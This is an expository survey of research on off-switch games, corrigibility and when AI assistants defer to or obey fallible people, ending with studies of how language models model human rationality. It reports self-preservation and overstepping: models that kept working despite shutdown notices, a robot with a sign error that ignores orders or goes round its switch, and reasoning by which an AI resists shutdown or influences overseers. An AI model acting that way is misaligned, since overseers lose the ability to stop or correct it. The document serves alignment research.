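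An assistant may be able to infer from someone's behaviour whether they are teaching. Ho and colleagues showed the grid demonstrations to a simulated observer that was unsure whether the demonstrators were teaching, and it rated the teachers' routes as more deliberately informative than the others. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, used a similar approach for spoken advice about which mushrooms to pick. A guide who expects to supervise the next choice might just point to a mushroom, while one who expects the learner to forage alone would do better to explain which colours are poisonous. A listener who misjudges how far ahead the guide is thinking will draw the wrong conclusions about the other mushrooms. Inferring how far ahead the guide was thinking, together with the rewards, reduced the risk of such mistakes.

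## Whether to leave the off switch to a fallible person

An assistant that has formed a view of what a person wants still has to decide whether to let that person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this decision as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U but cannot write it down, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

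- Act at once, which yields U. This covers every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the off switch.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Wait, which means telling the person what it plans to do. If the person allows the action, it yields U. If they switch the robot off, the result is 0.

As in any assistance game, the robot and the human share a payoff, so the robot gains nothing from staying on for its own sake. U is how much better or worse the action is than stopping, which makes the value of stopping 0.

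### Why an uncertain robot waits

Suppose the person is perfectly rational and allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected payoff of waiting minus that of the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

Waiting is better than switching off by the amount of benefit the person would allow, and better than acting by the amount of harm they would prevent. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action's utility U could be either positive or negative.

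*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice agrees, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more optimistic and thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the advantage of asking has shrunk from 8 points to half a point.

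Asking helps only because Alice's answer depends on U. If lightning might trip the switch at random, waiting for it would be no better than choosing between acting and stopping. A robot that is certain of U also learns nothing from Alice's answer. If it believes she is perfectly rational, it is indifferent between waiting for her and deciding alone. If it thinks she might make mistakes, it expects to do better by deciding alone.

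Thorstad argues that a request to shut down should change what a robot believes, because it is a credible sign that carrying on could be disastrous. The evidence from language models is mixed. Thorstad reviews a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, and giving the reason for the shutdown also worked.

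### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Putting a prominent off switch within the child's reach would be reckless, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly. The same reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the toddler's poor judgement.

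They then assume a Boltzmann-rational person, and a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² · s − |μ| · P(correction)

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they were random.

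Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold from this model. The robot does at least as well by waiting if

|μ| ≤ β · σ² / 2

where β is the person's rationality level. If the robot expects the action to be worth 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1, it should wait for a person with a β of 2 or more. With a standard deviation of 2, a β of 0.5 is enough. A car that expects driving on to be worth 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1, should wait only for someone with a β of at least 20.

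A designer could make a robot wait more often by exaggerating its uncertainty. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful, because it ignored good evidence about what the person wanted. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### The decision in two numbers

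A smaller version of the game makes it easier to compare the two errors about the person. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the person judges it correctly with probability q. Acting is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If the robot waits, it gains 1 when the action is good and the person allows it, and loses 1 when the action is bad and the person allows it by mistake. Waiting is therefore worth

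pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1

The difference between the two is q − p, so the robot should wait only if q exceeds p, meaning that the person is more likely to be right about the action than the robot is in assuming that it is good. (If p is below one half, the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and q must exceed 1 − p.)

At p = 0.8, acting is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.7 if q is 0.9 and 0.5 if q is 0.7. A robot that underestimates the person, taking a q of 0.9 for 0.7, will act and get 0.6 instead of 0.7. A robot that overestimates the person, taking a q of 0.7 for 0.9, will wait and get 0.5 instead of 0.6. Both errors lose 0.1, so neither is safer as long as the robot is right about p.

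### When the robot is wrong about itself

If the robot still believes p is 0.8 but the true figure is 0.3, acting is worth −0.4, while waiting for a person with a q of 0.7 is worth 0. The table shows the robot's average payoff when it assumes a capable person and waits, and when it assumes a less capable one and acts.

| True p | True q | Assumes q = 0.9 and waits | Assumes q = 0.7 and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
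| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.4 |

Underestimating the person loses 0.1 in the first row and 0.6 in the third. Overestimating them loses 0.1 in the second row but gains 0.4 in the fourth, where a robot that judged the person correctly would act on its mistaken p. Assuming the person is capable can therefore protect the robot from its own error. The robot compares q with p, so if it has overestimated p, overestimating q as well can lead it to the right decision.

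In reward inference, it is often safer to underestimate the person, because the robot stays uncertain and later evidence can still correct it. The opposite is true when the robot has to decide whether to wait for the person. If it underestimates them, it acts on its own estimate instead of staying uncertain, and nobody can stop it.

Overestimating the person also does limited harm in this game. If the person allows the action, the robot does what it would have done without asking, and if they refuse, it does nothing. So waiting can be worse than acting only when the person blocks a useful action. Suppose a good action is still worth 1 but a bad one loses 10, and p is 0.95. The robot should then wait for anyone with a q above about 66 per cent, whereas with equal stakes the threshold would be 95 per cent.

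If the robot knows q but has no idea what p is, waiting is also the best choice under minimax regret. The largest regret from waiting is 1 − q, compared with 1 for either acting or switching off. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the largest regret from waiting is 0.5. Under maximin, a more cautious rule, the robot should switch itself off, since that guarantees a payoff of 0.

A Bayesian could object that the robot should correct p instead of overestimating the person. If it allows a 20 per cent chance that its p is 0.3 rather than 0.8, its average p falls to 0.7, and it becomes willing to wait for a person with a q of 0.7. A robot with well-founded doubts about itself therefore does not need to overestimate the person. Doing so is useful as insurance for an overconfident robot, which is also the least likely to correct p.

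### A person who really is unreliable

In the toddler's case, the car does worse by assuming that the person is capable. If the car is right with probability p = 0.99 and the toddler with probability q = 0.5, driving on is worth 0.98 and waiting 0.49, so a car that mistook the toddler for an expert would lose half the value of the trip. Even if the car had overestimated its own reliability and its true p were 0.7, driving on would be worth 0.4 and waiting only 0.2. Assuming that the person is capable protects the robot only if the person is better than the robot at judging the action, or if wrongly allowing an action would do far more harm than wrongly blocking one.

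Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that a robot stays willing to stop if it wrongly thinks the person is perfect. But if the person approves a plan with subtle harmful effects, the robot will conclude that the plan is good and act on that conclusion later.

In the small game, suppose the true p is 0.3 and the true q is 0.7. The person then approves 21 per cent of proposals correctly and 21 per cent by mistake, so an approved action is as likely to be bad as good. A robot that overestimates the person by assuming q = 1 will first submit an action to their check, then become certain the action is good once they approve it. If asking takes any effort, the robot will not ask about that action again.

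A designer could use a high estimate of q to decide whether the robot waits, and a lower one to interpret the person's answer. Using two estimates for the same person would make the robot somewhat inconsistent, but each would err in the direction that does less harm for its purpose.

### Mistaken vetoes and mistaken approvals

A single q hides a difference between blocking good actions and allowing bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot's decision depends on five quantities: the probability p that the action is good, its average benefit g if it is good, its average harm h if it is bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case, r₊ and r₋. Waiting is worth

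p · r₊ · g − (1 − p) · (1 − r₋) · h

and acting is worth pg − (1 − p)h. (The theorem as printed has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the last line of its proof is right.) The result holds for any distribution of U and any pattern of mistakes, so the robot does not need to assume a bell curve or the Boltzmann formula.

Suppose a lenient supervisor allows 95 per cent of good actions but blocks only 60 per cent of bad ones, while a strict supervisor blocks 95 per cent of bad actions but allows only 60 per cent of good ones. The benefits and harms are again 1 point each.

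| | p = 0.8 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Wait for the lenient supervisor | 0.68 | 0.005 |
| Wait for the strict supervisor | 0.47 | 0.145 |

A robot that believes p is 0.8 will wait for the lenient supervisor and bypass the strict one. If p is really 0.3, the strict supervisor would have helped more. An overconfident robot can therefore bypass the supervisor it needs even if it judges both supervisors perfectly.

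Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken person as a rational one who, with some probability, wants the exact opposite of what the real person wants. This lets them use standard game theory, which requires rational players. The substitution doesn't change the robot's calculation, because with only two options, every mistake means picking the worse one.

### A person who sees something else

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and the assistant each see part of the situation. In one example, the person wants the assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth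 0. The table shows the payoff from running it.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1 points, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2. Together they earn 1 point on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, and the person keeps the same policy, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without waiting for the person, even when the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing.

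Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the person's information includes everything useful that the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if its own information includes everything useful that the person knows. Between these extremes, telling the person more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant where the version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the assistant should always wait if the person sees only the first digit. If the person sees the full number, the assistant should run one type of code at once and wait with the other, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33.

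In this variant, the person can infer from the assistant's waiting which type of code it has. This clue is more useful when the person can tell version 1.0 from 1.1. But the assistant may defer less even when the person ignores the clue, so the effect does not depend on signalling. Better communication also has mixed results. An assistant that can tell the person everything it sees can always defer, but allowing it one extra message can reduce how often it should wait from always to almost never. How often an assistant waits is therefore a poor measure of how much it trusts the person.

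Neth also imagines that Rob sometimes mishears Alice's "yes" as "no", or the reverse. The more confident Rob is, the fewer errors it takes to remove its reason to wait. With the range from −40 to 60, Rob should still ask Alice unless it mishears more than 31 per cent of her answers. With the range from −10 to 90, booking without asking becomes the better choice once Rob mishears just over 1.2 per cent.

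### More rounds, and more robots

Freedman and Gleave also let the game last for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two actions, worth −1 and +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to switch off. The robot can infer that the action is bad, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose the other. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves the problem, because choosing "off" over "wait" shows that the robot has nothing useful left to offer.

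People also find it harder to judge a long plan than a single step. If a robot knows that they wrongly reject 10 per cent of good plans, it may sometimes ignore their rejections. Asking about one small step at a time should make their answers more reliable, but a household robot would then ask before picking up every mug. In the small game, if asking loses the robot c points, it should wait only if q exceeds p by more than c. In Freedman and Gleave's examples, robots that disobeyed usually paused or tried something more cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the action the person had rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest measuring degrees of corrigibility.

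An AI system that would wait for human approval if it were acting alone may not wait when another system is involved. Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. If both systems wait for approval, each gets 6 points. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, the one that waits gets 2. A system that expects its rival to act therefore does better by acting too, however much it trusts its own supervisor.

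### Robots with no reason to wait

A robot may be too certain because of how its designers built it, regardless of the evidence. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the robot first learns from the person's choices. In their example, a person compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot learns her taste from these comparisons and then compares a new recipe with the best one she knows. She makes random mistakes both when she compares risottos and when she decides whether to allow the new recipe.

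Benavoli and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times, with 30 noisy comparisons each time. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's taste never deferred to her. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and three methods of approximating that uncertainty gave similar results. The researchers conclude that designers should not rely on models that give no measure of uncertainty. They also show that if communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

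In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) describes a robot that is certain of both its goal and its own competence, and sees human oversight only as a risk of interruption. Such a robot might have no wish to harm anyone and still make itself indispensable, or influence the people in charge, so that they never use the switch. Clark accepts that a robot with calibrated uncertainty would prefer to defer to a sufficiently rational person. A robot whose reward function is coded wrongly may resist for another reason, which *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes from a reply by Carey.

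Even an uncertain robot may have reason not to wait for the person's answer. The argument for waiting resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that maximises expected utility and is sure to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that AI systems will meet these conditions. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update badly can have good reason to refuse free information. Some decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that replace a single probability with a range, can also lead an agent to avoid information. An agent following such a rule gives special weight to the chance that the evidence is misleading. A designer who adopts one to make a robot cautious about rewards may therefore weaken its reason to wait.

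### Forced choices and a switch that comes first

A robot may also underestimate people because of the way it questions them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people with incomplete preferences, who cannot rank some pairs of options. For example, an employee deciding on a refund might care about both the money and the company's returns policy, but have no fixed way to weigh one against the other. If a training program forces her to choose, she may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will take the inconsistency for error.

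Suppose half of her comparisons are of this kind and she decides those by coin toss, while she always gets the other half right. She will look 75 per cent reliable. A robot with a p of 0.8 will therefore bypass her, even when its action is worse for both the money and the policy and she would always have blocked it. Allowing her to answer "I can't compare these" would remove the false impression of carelessness. The same problem could arise when developers of language models require raters to pick one of two answers.

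Benavoli and colleagues also propose a rule under which the robot first compares its options by whether they respect the person's shutdown instruction, and compares their other benefits only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can outweigh an order to stop. The robot has no reason to seek shutdown either, because it prefers to stay on when the person wants it on. It does not need to estimate how rational the person is before it obeys, so the car would obey the toddler's order to stop if the designers had given the toddler that authority.

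## Obeying orders when the assistant's own model may be wrong

An off switch only lets a person prevent an action, but people also order assistants to do things. A self-driving car that is going too fast in the snow should let its driver take over, but it should not hand control to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. Milli and colleagues use these cases to introduce their model, in which a robot infers from a person's orders how much weight that person gives to each feature of an action. The robot can follow each order or do something else.

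In this model, obedience is the probability that the robot carries out the latest order. Autonomy advantage is the average extra reward the robot earns compared with one that carries out every order. A robot earns nothing extra when it obeys, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

### What a well-informed robot gains by disobeying

A robot with an accurate prior and an accurate model of the person can always choose to obey, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. On average, it therefore does at least as well as a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that obeying every order is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational.

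Suppose a person repeatedly orders either the steady route for the coffee cup, worth 1 point, or the jerky route, worth 0. At β = 0.5 they order the steady route 62 per cent of the time, so an obedient robot averages 0.62 points. A robot that takes whichever route the person has ordered more often will eventually take the steady route every time and earn 1 point, 0.38 more than the obedient robot's average. The table shows how quickly this advantage grows.

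| Person's β | Advantage after 5 orders | After 25 orders | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The less rational person leaves the robot more room to improve on their orders, but those orders are also weaker evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn from them. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the robot chose among ten actions, each with ten features, and the person's β was usually 0.5. As the robot learned, its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

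### The first order

A designer may want a robot to be especially obedient at first, when it has received only a few orders and has little information. The maximum-likelihood robot behaves this way. It picks the weights that make the orders most probable, and it acts the same whatever β it assumes. After one order, those weights normally make the ordered action look best. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot will obey the first order if at least one robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would. A robot with a strong prior may overrule the same order.

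Even the maximum-likelihood robot disobeys an order that would not be best under any set of weights. Suppose it can add zero, one or two spoonfuls of sugar to a drink, and its only feature is the amount of sugar. If sugar has a positive weight, two spoonfuls are best, and if the weight is negative, none is best. Because the robot cannot represent a preference for a moderate amount, a person who orders one spoonful will never get it, even though they have made no mistake.

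### Missing features and extra features

Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features the person cared about, and others whose models included irrelevant ones. Robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and some earned less than they would have by obeying every order. Robots with extra features obeyed more often than a robot with the correct model, but they still earned more than they would have by obeying every order, and in the long run this advantage reached its maximum.

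The number of features limits which orders the robot can make sense of. If it has ten actions and one feature, only the actions with the most and the least of that feature can be best, so it would refuse orders to take any of the other eight. With nine or more features that vary at random, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights. A robot that lacks the relevant feature has to treat a sensible order as a slip, so it underestimates the person even if it has the right β. A robot with extra features may at first mistake a slip for a preference, but later orders can correct this.

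Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. Extra features give the robot more weights to learn, but they cannot make it rule out the true reward function, because it can still give the irrelevant ones a weight of zero. Adding imaginary options to the person's choice set, however, can make the robot rule out the true reward function.

### A trial period of obedience

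A robot can also test its own model before relying on it. In another simulation, the robot obeyed the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate. For each order, it checked whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. A robot with an adequate set of features should almost always have obeyed. If it would have disobeyed too often, the robot concluded that its model was missing features and kept obeying. Otherwise, it began to act on its own estimate. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

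The test is better at catching large gaps than small ones. In a world with ten actions and ten random features, a robot whose model lacked one feature could still find weights to explain any single order, so it would pass the test every time, even though the missing feature might be the one the person cared about most.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err towards obedience until their models are more reliable. An obedient robot does only as badly as the person giving the orders, while a robot that acts on a bad model can do much worse. However, obeying an order to act is riskier than obeying an order to stop. In the off-switch game, a robot that trusts the person too much either does what it had already planned or does nothing, but a robot that trusts every order may do something harmful that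 it would never have chosen. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, likewise warn that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but add that machines can be wrong to refuse and that operators should not always accept a refusal.

### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a fault that makes a robot ignore orders even from a person it assumes is highly reliable. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, but the robot does not know this could have happened. It assumes that the person gives the best order more than 99 per cent of the time and chooses at random otherwise.

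| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value calculated by the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is better in both cases, so an order to take the safe action gives it no information about θ. It attributes the order to one of the person's rare mistakes and takes the risky action anyway. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, and losing 50 points in those cases contributes −2.5 to the average. All the other cases together can contribute at most 1.45, so even a person who never makes mistakes cannot raise the average above −1.05.

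Letting the person order a shutdown does not help. Shutdown is worth 0 points and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order. Because it is certain that continuing is good, it has no reason to wait for even a very reliable person, as in the small off-switch game. Raising its estimate of the person's reliability from 99 to 99.9999 per cent would not change its decision.

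A robot with a generous view of a person will therefore still not defer to them if it cannot represent what they are trying to correct. The robot in Milli and colleagues' simulations lacked a feature, and the one in this game cannot consider that its formula might be wrong. In an introduction to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Adam Gleave describes a robot that is certain someone loves vanilla ice cream. It will not change its mind when they ask for chocolate, and may decide that they are embarrassed to admit to liking such a plain flavor.

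Carey chose the numbers to make the point, and smaller stakes would weaken it. With the same chance of an error, the average is negative for even the best person only if the possible loss exceeds 29 points. But the robot would ignore the shutdown order whatever the stakes, because its decision depends only on its own faulty calculation.

### Hard-coding the shutdown

The obvious remedy is to make the robot shut down on command, whatever it thinks of the order. The person can order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the robot reaches the point where the switch works. A robot without the fault obeys the first order and earns 1 point. A faulty robot ignores it but then has to shut down and earns 0, so the average is 0.9 points.

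This success depends on the robot having no way to avoid the switch. Carey tried several variants, and the table shows whether the person has a strategy with a positive average in each.

| Shutdown rule | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Positive average possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides for itself | Continues | No |
| Hard-coded | Shuts down | Yes |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can go round the switch | Goes round it | No |
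| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a robot without the fault also does | No |
| The same, with shutdown worth as much as continuing, and a small penalty for going round | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but with a small gain from going round | Goes round it | No |

In the third variant, the robot expects the person to let it continue, since it believes continuing is best. It goes around the switch only because it allows for a small chance that the person will order a shutdown by mistake. The last two variants use a simple form of utility indifference, a proposal to compensate a robot for shutting down so that it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. Whether this works depends on details that a designer may not foresee. For example, the robot might gain slightly by reusing the switch's parts or its computing power, which would be enough to make it avoid the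 switch.

Carey also shows that a trial period of obedience can fail to detect a faulty model. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when it acts on its own. During the trial, the person repeatedly orders the good action. The robot predicts every order correctly, passes the trial and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would never obey a shutdown order again.

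Carey argues that a shutdown command should work even if the robot's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. A small separate module, simple enough for programmers to verify, should be able to override the rest of the system. The robot would also need some small incentive to keep the module and none to disable or evade it, even when other parts of its program are wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

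### Deference that fades with learning

Carey's faulty robot is falsely certain from the start, but a robot that starts out uncertain can also become falsely certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where researchers study assistance games.

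In the essay's example, a robot thinks that people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, but a programmer lunges for the off switch, and the robot infers that people don't want blue paperclips. If it guesses between the other two, it has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it gets half the possible value. It should therefore let people switch it off if they would achieve more than half the possible value without it. If a thousand equally likely possibilities were left, they would only need to achieve more than a thousandth of the possible value.

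However, the robot could also refuse to shut down, find out what people want and then provide it. If finding out uses up 5 per cent of the possible value, the robot should accept shutdown only if people would achieve more than 95 per cent of that value on their own. Because the robot can foresee that it will learn what people want, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has finished learning.

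Losing uncertainty is harmless if the robot learns the right thing. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model eventually follows only the best orders, and they count this as a success. It is dangerous when the uncertainty disappears but an error remains. In the essay's example, a robot is certain that people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks people their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and then has no further use for them. Their answer removed the uncertainty that had made the robot defer, but did not correct its mistake about paperclips.

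In one version of the off-switch game, the robot's belief about an action's value follows a bell curve. If the expected value stays the same, halving the standard deviation quadruples the rationality β a person needs before the robot will defer to them. A robot that grows more confident therefore requires more rational supervisors, whether or not its confidence is justified.

### Russell's replies

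Russell answers that a robot could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Staying on to observe can also do harm, since the robot might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless it is certain that people would allow this, it has a reason to let them decide whether it stays on. If it ends up only slightly wrong, and people get 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they are probably still much better off than without its help.

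Yudkowsky replies that the robot can stop investigating while still uncertain, once it expects to find nothing more worth learning, and will then act on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects this average to be far from human values under any learning rule people currently know how to write. People could safely leave a robot with a perfect rule running, but if one line of the rule turned out to be wrong, they still could not correct the robot.

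The essay concludes that they disagree mainly about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The results on bias support Yudkowsky, because a broad prior does not protect a robot that misreads the evidence, as with the student whose papers were always late. Similarly, a commenter on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that human irrationality causes few problems if the robot knows exactly how people are irrational. Deference fails in the long run because the robot has the wrong model of people's behaviour or the wrong prior over their values.

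A robot could also treat repeated surprises as a sign that its list of possibilities is incomplete. Carey's faulty robot gives a shutdown order a probability of less than 1 per cent. Five independent shutdown orders would have a probability of less than one in ten billion, so a robot that monitored its own predictions should start to doubt its model instead of the person. This would extend Milli and colleagues' test for as long as the robot operates. Monitoring would not help if the first ignored order led to disaster, or if the robot confused two actions and so predicted every order correctly.

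### Keeping the doubt alive

Jeremy Gillen restates the problem in a 2025 essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Under the original idea of corrigibility, an AI system understands that it may be flawed, and it has to keep that understanding whatever else it learns. It is easy to write a toy prior in which one belief never changes, but building the same fixed doubt into a general reasoner would be much harder, because the reasoner has to become confident about many other things to be useful.

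Gillen compares testing AI systems with testing a cargo ship on a lake. The builders can repair every leak they find, but the ship must survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear. An AI system may likewise pass every available test and reveal an unintended goal only after it has run research projects, examined its own habits and helped redesign itself. A trial period of obedience has the same weakness if the robot's later work differs greatly from the trial.

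Clark argues that an AI system with a benevolent goal still needs to doubt itself. Suppose a system aims to maximise the total welfare of 8.1 billion people, is certain of this goal and does not expect oversight to catch its mistakes. If about 20,000 people at AI companies and regulators can overrule it, they are roughly 2.5 millionths of the population. Manipulating them would reduce total welfare by at most about that fraction, if people have similar levels of welfare. Concern for their welfare would therefore deter the system only if it had very little to gain from escaping their control. The figures are rough, and manipulating the wider public would reduce total welfare more. Clark's most important exception is a system that expects oversight to correct its errors, because it has a reason to keep its overseers independent however few they are.

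### Deference as a goal of its own

Other researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to produce deference. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides an agent's objective into five parts: deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, limited side effects and the task itself. The parts' weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game, even when neither side sees everything. The separate goal of preserving access to the switch is meant to stop the agent from bypassing it, as Carey's robot did. But a sign error in the deference part could undo the protection, so programmers would have to verify that part with particular care.

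Potham (2025) goes further by proposing a model that would accept shutdown unconditionally and whose only goal is to keep the people in charge able to understand, guide and modify it. Gillen objects to a similar proposal by Max Harms because the AI system no longer needs to believe that it may be flawed. It refrains from changing its successors only because people do not want it to, so it may have an incentive to let people make mistakes that suit it. Harms relies on the system's strict preference against manipulation to prevent this.

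A robot can ask whether a person meant an order before deciding whether to obey it. The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which aims to preserve people's ability to achieve their goals, would sometimes ask for confirmation because it allows for human error. If a person gives a wrong order one time in ten and wrongly confirms it one time in ten, independently, one order in a hundred is both wrong and confirmed. Confirmation helps much less when the person has misunderstood the situation, because they will probably make the same mistake twice. The robot would also usually let people pause it, but might refuse if it thought the pause would temporarily take too much power away from people who rely on it. Its deference would then again depend on its own model being right.

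## Which way language-model assistants err, and what their makers choose

A robot's designer can write down the robot's model of human behavior and change it, but a language model acquires its own in training, so researchers have to infer it from the language model's answers. They can ask it to predict what people will choose, or show it a person's choice and ask what that person wants. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, did both with models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.

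### Predicting people's gambles

Liu and colleagues asked the models which of two gambles a person would take, such as $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from the choices13k dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. They then compared the models' predictions with people's real choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

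| | With people's choices | With the higher average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Real people | | 0.48 |

GPT-4o's predictions followed the average payoff almost exactly, while people's choices followed it only loosely. Four of the five models still predicted those choices better than the average payoff would have, so they had learned something about how people choose.

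When the models answered without reasoning, most of them favoured options with a higher average payoff less strongly than people do. This was no improvement, because they made different errors from people. On some problems, for instance, GPT-4-Turbo seemed to treat every outcome as equally likely.

Reasoning also made the answers more definite. When Liu and colleagues repeated the question on a sample of 1,000 problems, the reasoning models gave the same answer to each problem every time. Definite answers can increase the error even when they pick the more popular gamble. If 65 per cent of people take a gamble, predicting that everyone will is 35 points off, while predicting an even split is 15 points off. For three of the four models tested both ways, reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices but also increased the average squared error. A model can give a fixed answer without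 overestimating people, because the best guess about one person is the more popular gamble even when opinion is divided. But the lean towards the average payoff was only slightly weaker when the models had to estimate what share of people would take each gamble.

This test counts a choice as rational only if it has the highest average payoff. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 60 per cent chance of $10 gives up $1 on average, but may just dislike risk. Part of the gap between the models and people could therefore come from misjudging what people want rather than how well they choose. Either error could lead an assistant to give bad advice on insurance or savings.

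The models may be able to predict people's choices better than they do by default. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to what people had chosen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' default predictions are too rational partly because they were trained on books and articles whose editors had removed the mistakes.

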